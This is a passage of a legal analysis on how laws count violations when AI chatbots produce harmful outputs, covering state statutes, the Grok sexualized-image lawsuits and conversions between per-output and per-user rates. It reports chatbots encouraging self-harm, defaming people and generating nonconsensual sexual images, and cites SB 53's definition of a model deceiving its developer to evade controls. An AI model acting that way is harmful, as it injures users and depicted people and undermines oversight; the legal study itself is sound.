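Suppose the operator in the running example has no self-harm protocol, all 10,000 harmful outputs encourage self-harm, and each of the 2,500 users who received them can show an injury. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires an operator to prevent its chatbot from engaging with users unless the operator maintains such a protocol. Different words in that clause support different counts of violations.

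| Reading | Words that support it | Violations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each harmful output | "production of suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content to the user" | 10,000 | $10 million |
| Each harmful conversation | "engaging with users" | 4,000 | $4 million |
| The missing protocol | "unless the operator maintains a protocol" | 1, claimed by 2,500 users | $2.5 million |

Counting outputs has the least support. The words about producing content describe the protocol's purpose, so an operator that maintains a protocol can comply with the clause even if its chatbot sometimes produces that content.

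The second reading follows the statute's wording more closely. The operator must prevent the chatbot from *engaging* with users unless it has a protocol, so the law forbids every conversation held without one. The difficulty is that this includes harmless conversations. The 2,500 injured users had 25,000 conversations that month, and at $1,000 each they could claim $25 million, more than if every harmful output counted. The operator would answer that SB 243 compensates people for an injury "as a result of a violation", and that 21,000 of those conversations injured nobody.

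The third reading fits the text best, since the operator failed to do one thing. The total is still more than the $1,000 for a single policy failure in the first section, because SB 243 gives a claim to each person who suffers an injury. Each of the 2,500 users can therefore recover $1,000 for the same missing protocol. When injured people sue, the total is at least one award per successful claimant, even if the court finds a single violation.

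Proof of injury could therefore easily affect the total more than which unit is chosen. The choice between counting outputs and counting the failure changes the total by a factor of four. *When AI Feels Human* predicts a great deal of litigation over what qualifies as an injury. If only 250 of the 2,500 users can show one, the total under the third reading falls to $250,000.

The unit also matters least for the worst harms, because a claimant gets her actual damages if they exceed $1,000 per violation. For a family that has lost a child, actual damages would be many times that total, whether the chatbot gave four harmful answers or forty.

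Oregon's law would lead to a similar argument, because it also lets an injured individual sue and forbids access unless the operator has a protocol. PYMNTS's *Oregon Advances AI Chatbot Law With Private Liability Provision* noted that the law does not define how to count violations and suggested that each interaction could create liability. The attorney general cannot bring a test case to settle the question because, according to Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law*, the law does not provide for enforcement by that office.

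### California's count per affected child

SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, lets public prosecutors seek up to $5,000 "per affected child for each negligent violation" and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. The total therefore depends on the number of violations multiplied by the number of children each one affected.

If all 2,500 affected users in the running example were children and the operator negligently broke one duty, the maximum would be $12.5 million. If a court counted each output as a violation affecting one child, the maximum would be $50 million. The two totals again differ by a factor of four, whereas in the first section the same choice changed the total by a factor of ten thousand. Illinois narrowed the range in a similar way when it limited its biometric law to one recovery per person.

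The act defines "child" and "covered harm" but not "affected child". For a harmful answer, the affected child is presumably the one who read it. But an operator must also assess the risks to children before it releases a chatbot, and it is much less clear whom a missing assessment affects. It might be the 2,500 children who received harmful answers, or every child who used the unassessed chatbot. If 100,000 of the million users were children, the second reading would allow a penalty of $500 million for one missing assessment.

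Several duties also overlap. An operator with no safeguards against self-harm content has probably failed both to implement a crisis protocol and to take reasonable measures against encouraging self-harm. The act lists these duties separately, so a prosecutor could count two violations for each child and double the maximum penalty.

Under an earlier draft, each failure to give a child the required notice about AI would have been a "discrete violation", according to the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis from June. The enacted text has no such clause. An operator could argue that legislators considered counting each missed notice and decided against it. A prosecutor could answer that they dropped the clause because the penalty already grew with the number of children, or because nobody thought it necessary. The same analysis mentions that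 the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked for fuller definitions of "negligent" and "intentional" violations. The committee correctly replied that both terms are familiar from tort law, but their tort meanings don't establish how to count violations.

SB 1119 also changes what children can claim for themselves. A child who suffers actual harm can sue for actual damages but not a fixed sum, so those cases do not require counting violations. SB 243's duty to keep a self-harm protocol still covers users of all ages, and a child could presumably still claim $1,000 per violation of that duty. SB 1119 removes the rest of SB 243's protections for known minors, and its replacements start on July 1, 2027. New California laws usually take effect on January 1, so the text appears to leave a six-month gap in which an operator could stop reminding children to take breaks without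 violating either act.

Colorado's original AI act, passed in 2024 and then delayed, relied on the penalties in the state's consumer protection law, which counts a separate violation for each "consumer or transaction involved". Because the phrase includes both units, a court has to choose between them. In the running example, it could count 2,500 violations by consumer or, if each conversation is a transaction, 4,000 by transaction.

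### Days, caps and the chance to cure

New York's companion law sets its penalty by the day, but less clearly than California's AI Transparency Act, which makes each day a separate violation. New York allows up to $15,000 "per day for a violation" of the duty to have a protocol or the duty to give notices. An operator that lacked a protocol for the 30 days of the running example would owe at most $450,000. If it also gave no notices, that maximum might double to $900,000.

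The phrase does not settle whether it counts as two violations when two users each miss a notice on the same day. If it does, and 2,500 users each missed one notice, the maximum penalty would be $37.5 million. The words "a violation under" a named section fit better with one daily penalty for each section that the operator broke. This reading also explains the word "day", which would be almost unnecessary if each missed notice carried its own penalty.

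Idaho keeps "per violation" and limits the total instead. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* (2026) sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator, so violations after the 500th don't increase the penalty. In the running example, the penalty would be $500,000 whether a court counted outputs, conversations or users. The state would have no reason to argue for outputs over users. The operator could still persuade the court to count days, which would reduce the penalty to $30,000, or to count the policy failure, which would reduce it to $1,000.

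The Idaho cap does not limit actual damages, which the operator owes if they are greater. The cap also has no time period, so on a literal reading, an operator that had paid $500,000 could break the law for years without owing another fixed penalty. A court would more likely apply the cap to each case separately, but the act does not state that rule. The act also protects a model's developer when another company offers the chatbot to the public. If ten companies offered chatbots built on the same flawed model, Idaho could collect up to $5 million from them in fixed penalties and nothing from the model's developer.

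In Texas, the choice of unit can change the penalty for each violation as well as the number of violations. The state's AI governance act sets a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that a court finds curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it finds incurable. A flaw in a model looks curable because the company can retrain the model, but a harmful output looks incurable once someone has read it. The running example would cost the company at least $10,000 if the flaw were one curable violation, and at least $800 million if each of the 10,000 outputs were an incurable one. If the flaw were treated as a continuing violation for 30 days, the penalty would be between $60,000 and $1.2 million.

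Minimum penalties make this more serious, because a Texas judge could not accept a huge count and set the penalty at ten cents a violation, as the trial judge did in *Reader's Digest*. The $800 million is still unlikely, because the act's main prohibitions forbid developing or deploying an AI system with certain aims, such as encouraging people to harm themselves. *Develop* and *deploy* apply to the system, not to each answer it gives, and a company whose chatbot gives harmful answers by mistake did not have that aim.

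### Each access, download or use

Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, which turn pictures of real people into realistic fake nudes, has the most specific unit of any law in the table. The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits a service from letting a user access, download or use it to nudify an image. The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. If users made 10,000 fake nudes, each in a separate use, the service would face a maximum penalty of $5 billion for those uses.

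The Minnesota House Research Department's *H.F. 1606* describes an earlier version of the bill, which set a penalty of "not less than $500,000" for each use. The enacted law still counts each use but makes $500,000 the maximum, so a judge can set any lower amount. The legislature may have considered how large the total penalty for a popular website would be if every use carried at least $500,000.

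The duty contains no qualifier like "reasonable measures". If a general-purpose image generator refuses 999 requests for a fake nude and grants the thousandth, it has still allowed one use, unless the user needed real technical skill to make the picture, which the law exempts. The duty is therefore strictly about outputs, and how often the operator breaks it depends on chance.

The count is still open to dispute. A person who opens an app's page, downloads the app and makes one picture has arguably accessed, downloaded and used it, so one fake nude could support three penalties. The "or" joining those verbs may instead mean that any of the three is enough for one violation. Sampling adds another problem, since a user who dislikes the first picture can ask for a second from the same photograph. The law forbids using the service "to nudify an image". Five attempts might be a single use if "an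 image" means the original photograph, or five uses if each attempt counts separately.

When Minnesota sues, it counts uses regardless of who is in the picture, so a fake nude of two women is still one use. But each woman can bring her own claim for up to three times the actual damages she proves, as well as punitive damages. US copyright law similarly has different units for different claims.

### Missing documents and European ceilings

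California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both apply to large frontier developers and penalise the same kinds of failure. The New York list, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), includes missing documents, unreported incidents, forbidden statements and failure to follow the developer's own safety framework. It does not include harmful outputs, so ten thousand of them would matter only if they showed, for example, that a developer had skipped a test its framework required.

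The last item lets a developer influence the unit used to count its violations. If its framework promises to test every new model, releasing three untested models looks like three violations. If the framework promises only to maintain a testing programme, the same conduct may count as one. More specific promises therefore expose a developer to a higher count, which is awkward for a law meant to encourage clear safety plans.

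New York sets a higher maximum for each "subsequent violation," which could mean any later violation or only one that follows an earlier penalty. If three missing documents were discovered together, the maximum total penalty would be $7 million on the first reading and $3 million on the second. These amounts are much lower than in the superseded text on Counsel Stack's *New York § 1422* (2026), which included a penalty of up to $10 million.

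Like the GDPR, the EU's AI Act sets maximum fines rather than a fixed fine per violation. Under Article 99, authorities must also consider the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. But the Act does not repeat the GDPR's rule on linked infringements, so a company that breaches several duties through one flawed release cannot rely on that rule under the Act. Authorities must still keep their fines proportionate.

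### What counts as one incident

A developer that must report incidents has to decide what counts as one, often within days. SB 53 gives developers 15 days in most cases, and New York's law gives them 72 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs AI Curbs Bill Opposed by Tech Industry* (2025).

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" mostly by its consequences. Tampering with a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), stealing them, or losing control of a model counts if someone dies or is injured as a result. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the deception makes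 a catastrophe materially more likely.

The 10,000 harmful outputs in the running example would probably not amount to any critical safety incident, even if a court counted them as 10,000 violations of some other law. A single incident can also lead to several violations. A developer that failed to report a serious loss of control, lied about it publicly and ignored the response plan in its own framework would have committed three. If the incident injured 60 people, failing to report it would still be one violation, as in *Bittner*.

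Grouping is harder when similar events repeat. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that leads to certain harms, including a death. If one flaw contributes to three deaths in a month, the word "malfunctioning" suggests one incident with three results, but an authority that expects to hear about each death would want three reports. If a developer in New York treated ten events as one incident and filed one report, the attorney general could later count ten incidents. The nine missing reports would carry a maximum penalty of $25 million if each one after the first counted as a subsequent violation.

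SB 1119 requires operators to let outsiders report "an incident regarding a child safety risk" but does not define an incident. Since a child safety risk is only a foreseeable risk of harm, a parent could report a worrying conversation that hurt nobody, and two parents could report the same conversation. That suits a system meant to find problems early, but the number of reports is a poor substitute for the number of violations.

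The figure that SB 243 requires is even further from a count of violations. From July 2027, operators must report to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, without identifying anyone. The figure counts the times the safeguard worked and omits the referrals the chatbot should have made but didn't. It could rise because more users were in distress or because the chatbot had become better at detecting distress.

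## Deciding which outputs belong to the same violation

When a statute doesn't define what counts as one violation, someone has to decide which harmful outputs belong to the same violation. In the running example, the developer may have acted once, when it released a flawed model, or 10,000 times, once for each harmful answer the model gave. Philosophers have long disagreed about how to count acts, and their disagreement helps explain why both answers sound right.

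### One act or ten thousand

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man pumping poisoned water into a household's tank. He moves his arm, works the pump, fills the tank and poisons the people in the house. Anscombe thought these were four descriptions of one action. The philosopher Donald Davidson agreed, and added that a person's act ends with the movement of their body and that everything after it is a consequence. On this view, a developer that pressed a button to release its model and did nothing else acted once. "Releasing the model" and "telling a user how to harm herself" would describe the same act.

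Alvin Goldman rejected Davidson's view that these are one act in *A Theory of Human Action* (1970). He argued that if two names refer to the same thing, whatever is true of one must be true of the other. The man's arm movement caused the pump to work, but it would be odd to say that his poisoning the household caused it to work. Goldman therefore counted these as separate acts, each done by means of another. Davidson also has to accept, awkwardly, that if a developer released the model on the 1st and a user got a harmful answer on the 20th, the developer's act of harming her ended 19 days before anything happened to her.

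Neither view gives a court a usable number. Goldman's method produces far too many acts, because it treats answering a user, answering her at night and answering her in English as three different acts. Davidson's can produce too few. It counts killing ten people with one grenade as one act, but a court can convict the thrower of ten murders, because the law forbids killing a person and ten people are dead. The tailor who worked on a Sunday made thousands of movements but committed one offence. Davidson and Goldman could each accept both verdicts, since courts count instances of what the law forbids.

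A real developer also does more than press a button. It runs the servers, receives complaints and can switch the model off on any day, so even on Davidson's view it acts many times in a month. A penalty depends on which of those acts were wrong.

### Where the fault lies

A developer's knowledge and intentions concern its decisions, such as which safeguards to install and whether to keep a service running, but the harm to people comes from outputs. Counting only decisions would leave out how many people were hurt, and counting only outputs would treat the developer as if it had chosen each one.

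Oregon and Virginia faced this problem when they sued on November 23, 2026, over sexualized images made with Grok. The defendants include SpaceX, which now owns X and Grok's developer, formerly called xAI. In the Oregon Department of Justice's *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (2026), Attorney General Dan Rayfield accuses SpaceX of having "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". Virginia's complaint calls weak safeguards "not a failure but a feature", according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

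According to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), Oregon law allows a penalty of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation and Virginia law up to $2,500. The obvious candidate for a wilful act is the design decision to leave out a safeguard, but that is only one decision. To collect a penalty for each image, a state would have to argue that a company that knowingly leaves out a safeguard also knowingly makes every image the safeguard would have stopped. That argument is fair if the company could predict roughly how many such images there would be, but weaker for a kind of image that nobody had thought of.

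SpaceX blames the users. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, quotes a company statement that people who tried to make such images deliberately broke its terms and worked to get around its safeguards, which it promptly tightened. *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that xAI has also sued a South Carolina man for allegedly using Grok to make child sexual abuse material, its first such case against a user. The City of Baltimore takes the opposite view in its consumer protection complaint, *Mayor and City Council of Baltimore v. X Corp* (2026), which alleges that Grok "functions as the creator of these images".

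This argument about blame also affects the count. If each image is the user's act, the company's own act is supplying the tool, which it did once or a few times. If the company made the images, each one could be a violation.

Libel law offers a useful way to connect fault to outputs. Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, describes two routes to liability proposed by the law professor Eugene Volokh. An AI company may be at fault because someone told it that an output was false and defamatory, or because it designed or ran the program negligently. Notice concerns a particular statement and starts on a particular date, while negligent design covers every output that follows from it.

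### Four tests for grouping outputs

A regulator can ask four questions about any two harmful outputs.

1. Did they have the same cause? One sign is that the same safeguard should have stopped both.
2. Did they harm the same person?
3. Did they happen on the same occasion, such as one request or one sitting?
4. Did the operator learn of the problem between them, and have a reasonable chance to stop it?

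Courts and regulators already use versions of these four tests. In *Arcadian*, one hazard to 87 workers counted as one violation, and European data protection authorities look for a single course of conduct. But the tests themselves are a proposal rather than settled law, and they help only where the statute leaves open how to count violations.

A workable default is to count one violation for each affected person and each cause, and to start a new count after the operator has had notice and a chance to act. This gives weight to both harm and fault. The occasion matters less, but it is useful when nobody can identify the people harmed, because logs record requests even if they don't record who appears in a picture. It can also separate harms to the same person months apart.

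In the running example, one policy failure harmed 2,500 users, so the default gives 2,500 violations and a penalty of $2.5 million. Suppose the operator learned of the flaw on day 10 and could have fixed it by day 12, but did nothing. If 500 of those users received harmful outputs both before and after day 12, each counts as two violations, and the total rises to 3,000 violations and $3 million.

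The notice test seems to reward an operator for not checking its outputs. A regulator can avoid this by treating the operator as knowing whatever ordinary monitoring would have shown. The chatbot in the example gives a harmful answer once in 5,000 outputs, so a check of 15,000 random outputs, less than 1% of a day's traffic, would find at least one about 95% of the time. An operator that never ran such a check should not be able to claim that it went a month without knowing about the harmful answers.

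### Hard cases

Baltimore alleges that Grok could make up to four images from one text prompt in a few seconds. If all four show the same woman, they are one violation, since they share a cause, a victim and an occasion. Her lawyer could object that each image can spread separately, and that the company, not the user, designed the tool to make four. A court can account for these objections by setting a higher penalty for one violation. The argument for counting each image separately is stronger where the statute fixes the penalty.

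The number of people can also exceed the number of images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) found a Grok image of six young girls, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. Under the default, that output counts as six violations.

A regenerated answer usually belongs to the same violation as the answer it replaces, because both failures have the same cause and the same victim. This holds even though the safeguards had a new chance to work and failed again. If the model refuses nine times and complies on the tenth, there is one harmful output and one violation. The refusals don't excuse the violation, and they may hurt the developer's case because they show that the system could recognise the request as forbidden.

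Ten harmful turns in one conversation are also one violation by default. This is harder to accept, because the last nine turns add nothing to the count, even though the tenth may be the one that leads someone to hurt herself. If the company's monitoring flagged the third turn and staff had time to step in, the company had notice, and the later turns are a second violation. An automatic flag should count as notice even if nobody read it, because the company built it to find out about harmful turns, and a rule that ignored unread flags would encourage the company to leave them unread.

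By default, one image counts as one violation for each person depicted, however many people see it. Judge McVerry reached a similar result when he counted AP's transmission to 1,147 subscribers once. McClatchey's lawyers objected that the harm grows with the audience while the count stays the same. Here too, the penalty can reflect the audience if the statute allows it. Leaving the image up after notice is a separate failure, though. Engadget reports that 29% of the sexualized images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X on January 15. An operator that left such an image up after it knew about it and had time to remove it has committed a second violation against the child, but not one for every later view.

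An output that a tester elicits is evidence of a flaw, and it gives the operator notice once the tester reports it, but it should not add to the count. Otherwise an investigator could inflate the total by running the same prompt 10,000 times. The drawback of this rule is that some harms occur only in private chats, where a test may be the only way to find them. To address this, a regulator can use tests to prove the flaw and the operator's logs to count the people it harmed. One refusal in a test does not prove that the flaw is gone. Virginia's investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the state filed suit, according to Popular AI.

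Libel law poses a similar problem for claimants who ask a chatbot about themselves, because it requires that the statement reach a third party. One reader is enough, as *Defamation in the AI Era*, a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, points out, but the reader's reaction can matter. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT wrongly told a journalist, Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. *Defamation in the AI Age*, from the law firm Haynes Boone, reports that a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because Riehl had not believed the statement.

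The last case is a defect that returns after a fix. Suppose the developer in the running example cuts the rate of harmful answers from one in 5,000 outputs to one in 50,000. A short test would probably find nothing, but the model would still produce about 1,000 harmful outputs in the next month. The cause is the same, but the developer now has notice, so each person harmed in that month counts as a new violation. A developer that did nothing after notice would also face a new count, and with ten times as many harmful outputs it would probably have harmed many more people. The new count therefore does not punish an honest repair, as the developer will say it does. The repair is a reason to lower the penalty per violation.

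A developer may also renew the cause of the harmful outputs. A proposed class action alleges that xAI trains Grok on the abusive images Grok generates, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If that is true, each round of training is a new decision, and the resulting images may belong to a new violation even if they look just like the old ones.

### The same false statement told to 1,000 users

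Suppose a chatbot tells 1,000 users that the same man is a murderer. The cause and the affected person are the same each time, but there are 1,000 occasions, and he may lose a job or a friend because of any one of them. Libel law has dealt with a version of this problem since the 19th century.

English judges once treated every sale of a libellous newspaper as a new libel. In 1848 the Duke of Brunswick sent a servant to buy a newspaper issue that had attacked him 17 years earlier. The six-year deadline for suing over the original publication had passed, but the court held in 1849 that the sale to his servant was a new publication with its own deadline. A newspaper with a large circulation could therefore face a claim for every copy, and selling an old copy could expose it to a new claim at any time.

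Most US states now follow the single publication rule instead. One edition of a book or newspaper, or one broadcast, counts as one publication, however many people read or watch it. The injured person brings one lawsuit for all the harm, and the deadline to sue runs from the first release. Courts have extended the rule to web pages. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law, separate communications to different people are still separate publications, even if the wording is identical, as when someone sends the same letter to five employers.

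Answers generated separately for 1,000 users look more like letters than copies of a newspaper. In *What "Publication" Means in Defamation Cases*, a post on his law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Volokh considers the argument that a chatbot's answers are not published at all, because each goes to one user and the wording may vary. He replies that libel law has always covered writings sent to one person, such as personal letters. He was not counting publications, but the comparison with letters suggests that 1,000 separate answers are 1,000 publications.

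The developer can appeal to the purpose of the rule, which is to prevent endless lawsuits over one statement to the public, because its model makes the same accusation to everyone for the same reason. But it is hard to decide when the single publication happened. A newspaper's text exists on the day it goes on sale, while a model's false sentence does not exist until a user asks and the software samples it. If releasing the model were the publication, the man's deadline could pass before anyone had read the accusation. Counting from the first false answer would be only slightly better, since that answer appeared in a stranger's private chat.

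Separately generated answers therefore probably fall outside the single publication rule as it stands. In libel, damages depend mostly on harm and not on a fixed sum per publication, so this has a limited effect on the amount of money. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Possible Damages in Lawsuits Against AI Companies for Defamatory Communications* notes that one answer to one user will usually do limited harm, though it could do a lot if the user is deciding whether to hire the claimant. The claimant may also find more readers if a court orders the company to produce its logs. He may recover for harm caused when readers repeat the accusation, if the company could have foreseen it. The number of publications mainly affects deadlines and how many lawsuits he can bring.

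If a statute instead awarded $1,000 for each false statement, the man could claim $1 million before showing any harm. It would be better to count one violation for each accusation against each person, and a new one if the accusation continues after the person complains. Someone who has lost three jobs because of three separate answers could fairly object that $1,000 is far too little. He should be able to claim his actual losses instead, as he could under California's companion chatbot law.

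Grouping by accusation also avoids arguments over wording. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes a lawsuit by a man named Grybniak against Google and X over AI outputs about him. According to one output, he had been "legally held responsible for making material misrepresentations"; according to another, a federal court had ruled that he committed securities fraud. He says no court found him liable for fraud, and Volokh found no such ruling, though a court did find that he had failed to register with regulators. The two outputs make much the same accusation in different words, so for one company they would count as one violation. Google's outputs would not be grouped with X's, because they are different companies with different models.

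### The sexualized images made with Grok

The published estimates count images that Grok posted on X around New Year 2026. Conger and colleagues got the total number of images from an analytics company, Tweet Binder. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to identify women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. From this they estimated that at least 1.8 million of the images, or 41% of the total, were sexualized images of women.

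CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period and classed 12,995 of them as sexualized. It scaled this up to all 4.6 million images from the period and estimated that 3,002,712 were sexualized, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* shows. CCDH's estimate of 23,338 sexualized images of children is based on only 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives it a range of about 19,000 to 28,000.

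A third analysis, AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 images. About 81% of those people appeared to be women, which suggests a share close to the 41% that Conger and colleagues found.

None of these figures is a count of violations. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so the picture Elon Musk posted of himself in a bikini would qualify. The group also cautioned that it had not examined the prompts or original photos or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. A law against nonconsensual images would exclude some of the three million. But the estimates also omit anything people made privately in Grok's app and on its website.

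Lawyers can introduce errors when they reuse such figures. One paragraph of Baltimore's complaint describes the 1.8 million images as showing women, men and children, although a later one correctly describes them as showing women. The Record reports that the two states' suits give CCDH's period as eight days instead of 11. That would not change a penalty per image but would reduce a penalty per day by 27%.

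The authorities have mostly avoided counting images. Baltimore wants a civil penalty for each violation of its consumer protection ordinance and estimates that 175,000 to 180,000 residents have X accounts. Oregon has asked the court to count each misrepresentation, omission or unconscionable tactic separately, according to Popular AI. If Oregon proved 20, the maximum penalty would be $500,000, a small sum for SpaceX. Virginia alleges that SpaceX, X and xAI misled millions of Virginians (Blair and Lewis, 2026, *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes*). If a court counted two million people once each, the maximum penalty at $2,500 each would be $5 billion.

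In private lawsuits, claimants represent the people shown in the images. *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), a proposed class action filed in California on January 23, concerns women and girls whom Grok showed undressed in deepfakes. In a second case, *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), two of the three plaintiffs are minors.

The table applies the invented penalty of $1,000 per violation to the worldwide estimates. A real state could count only the violations its own law covers.

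| Unit | Number | Total at $1,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1.8 million to 3.0 million | $1.8 billion to $3.0 billion |
| Request | 450,000 to 3.0 million | $450 million to $3.0 billion |
| Person depicted | Perhaps 160,000 to 265,000 | $160 million to $265 million |
| Design decision | 1 to 4 | $1,000 to $4,000 |

The range for requests is wide because a request could produce one to four images. The lowest figure comes from assuming 1.8 million images at four per request, and the highest from assuming three million at one per request.

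The number of people is the least certain. We calculated it using about eleven images per person, the ratio of videos to people on the Mr. Deepfakes forum. But Grok's users also altered pictures of people who were not famous, many of whom may have appeared only once or twice, which would make the number of people much higher. The Record reports that the two attorneys general put the number of victims in the millions. That figure may include people who merely saw the pictures, because millions of people could have been depicted only if most of them appeared in very few images.

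The company made at least four decisions that a court could count. If the complaints are right, it released the editing feature without adequate safeguards. It then kept the feature running as the images spread. On January 8 it limited image creation on X to paying users instead of switching it off. About a week later, it tightened the rules for Grok's X account but not for the app or website.

The default rule counts one violation per person depicted, and a second if Grok altered that person's picture again after the company had notice, so the date of notice matters. Baltimore points to posts from Grok's own account around January 2 that admitted "lapses in safeguards". But one of those posts ends with a count of its own characters, which suggests that the model wrote it, and the company could argue that a sampled output is not an admission by anyone at xAI. The restriction on January 8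 is better evidence of notice, since managers presumably knew what they were restricting. At least 30 attorneys general also wrote to xAI demanding that it stop the images and remove existing ones, according to the Office of the Attorney General for D.C.'s *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood of Nonconsensual, Sexually Explicit*.

If notice came on January 2, it preceded six of the nine days that Conger and colleagues studied. If it came on January 8, it preceded almost none of that period, and the second count would consist mostly of later images that the estimates do not cover.

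A person can also give notice for herself. KTVZ reports that Ashley St. Clair alleges in her own suit that Grok kept making deepfakes of her after she publicly told it that she did not consent. xAI could say that telling a chatbot is not telling the company, but it had set up Grok's account to take requests about people's photos from anyone on X, so it should have given the people in those photos a way to refuse. On that view, St. Clair's message would start a new count for her, even if the company did not yet have notice about anyone else.

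## Converting between rates per output, per conversation and per user

A regulator may choose one unit and find that the only available figure uses another. The published estimates for Grok count images, for example, but the default rule counts the people in them. A company may publish the share of messages that broke its policy when the statute counts users. Converting one rate into another is harder because harmful outputs usually cluster among some users instead of being spread at random.

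### What each rate leaves out

In the running example, 0.02% of outputs are harmful, 0.04% of conversations contain at least one harmful output, and 0.25% of users receive at least one. A user who receives one harmful output adds as much to the rate per user as a user who receives forty, so a regulator cannot work out the number of harmful outputs from that rate alone.

Suppose the developer announces only that violations occur "0.04% of the time". That could mean 20,000 harmful outputs, 4,000 affected conversations or 400 affected users. At $1,000 each, the total would be $20 million, $4 million or $400,000. A rate per user also needs a period, because someone who gets no harmful output this week may get one next week.

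A reader also needs to know which conversations a company counted. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that its new model gave the desired response in 91% of more than 1,000 test conversations about self-harm and suicide. The error rate was therefore 9%, but OpenAI had picked conversations that were likely to go wrong, and it cautions that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. In its May 2026 post on context, OpenAI reported that safe responses in long test conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%, but it did not give the starting rate. The rate could have risen from 60% to 90%, or from 20% to 30%.

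The choice of denominator can more than double a rate without any change in the model's answers. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, most of them rewritten from real chats. It checked each reply against its own rules, such as not flattering users and not posing as a human. Each message had about three rules that a reply might break, which made 3,147 checks across all the messages. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks, the lowest share of any model, but broke at least one rule in 32.2% of its replies.

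### The chance of at least one harmful output

Suppose each output has the same probability *p* of being harmful, and that no output affects any other. Each output is then harmless with probability 1 − *p*. The probability that *k* outputs are all harmless is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times, or (1 − *p*)^*k*. In every other case at least one is harmful, so the probability of at least one harmful output is:

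1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each output independently has a *p* = 5% chance of being harmful, a user who gets *k* = 14 outputs has a 51% chance of getting at least one harmful output. When *p* times *k* is very small, this chance is close to *p* times *k*.

In the running example, *p* is 0.02%. A conversation has 5 outputs and a user gets 50, so the formula gives a chance of 0.09996% per conversation and 0.9951% per user. The table shows these chances multiplied by 10 million conversations and 1 million users.

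| | If outputs were independent | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Affected conversations | 9,996 | 4,000 |
| Affected users | 9,951 | 2,500 |

If outputs were independent, almost every harmful output would reach a different user, because harmful outputs are so rare. In the example, each affected user received four harmful outputs on average. A regulator who applied the formula to the rate per output alone would therefore overstate the number of affected users by a factor of four.

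Using the formula in reverse causes the opposite error. If the regulator knew only that 0.25% of users were affected, the formula would give about 2,500 harmful outputs instead of the actual 10,000. Under a law that counts outputs, the bill would be $2.5 million, a quarter of what the developer owed.

The error is smaller when violations cluster less. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of its checks, with about 3.2 checks per reply. The formula would predict that about 38% of replies broke at least one rule, not far above the actual 32.2%.

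An exact conversion that does not assume independence also requires the average number of harmful outputs per affected user. The rate per user equals the rate per output times the number of outputs per user, divided by that average. In the example, that is 0.02% × 50 ÷ 4, or 0.25%. The same calculation for conversations is 0.02% × 5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.04%. A rule that makes developers report a violation rate should therefore also make them report the average number of harmful outputs per affected user or conversation.

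Without that average, a regulator can still estimate the minimum and maximum number of users affected. In the example, no user received more than 50 outputs, so the 10,000 harmful outputs reached at least 200 users and at most 10,000. If the law counts users, the total penalty is between $200,000 and $10 million. That range is too wide for a judgment, but it may show that a developer's figure is impossible.

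### Signs of distress among ChatGPT users

OpenAI's October 2025 estimates show how much the unit can change the impression a figure gives.

| Sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning, thoughts or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |

Only 3 in 10,000 messages show signs of emotional attachment, but 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. For psychosis or mania, the figure is about 560,000.

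These figures describe users' messages, not ChatGPT's answers, so none of them is a violation rate. Multiplying the 0.05% of messages by the 9% failure rate from OpenAI's tests would not give a violation rate either, because the test conversations were unusually hard.

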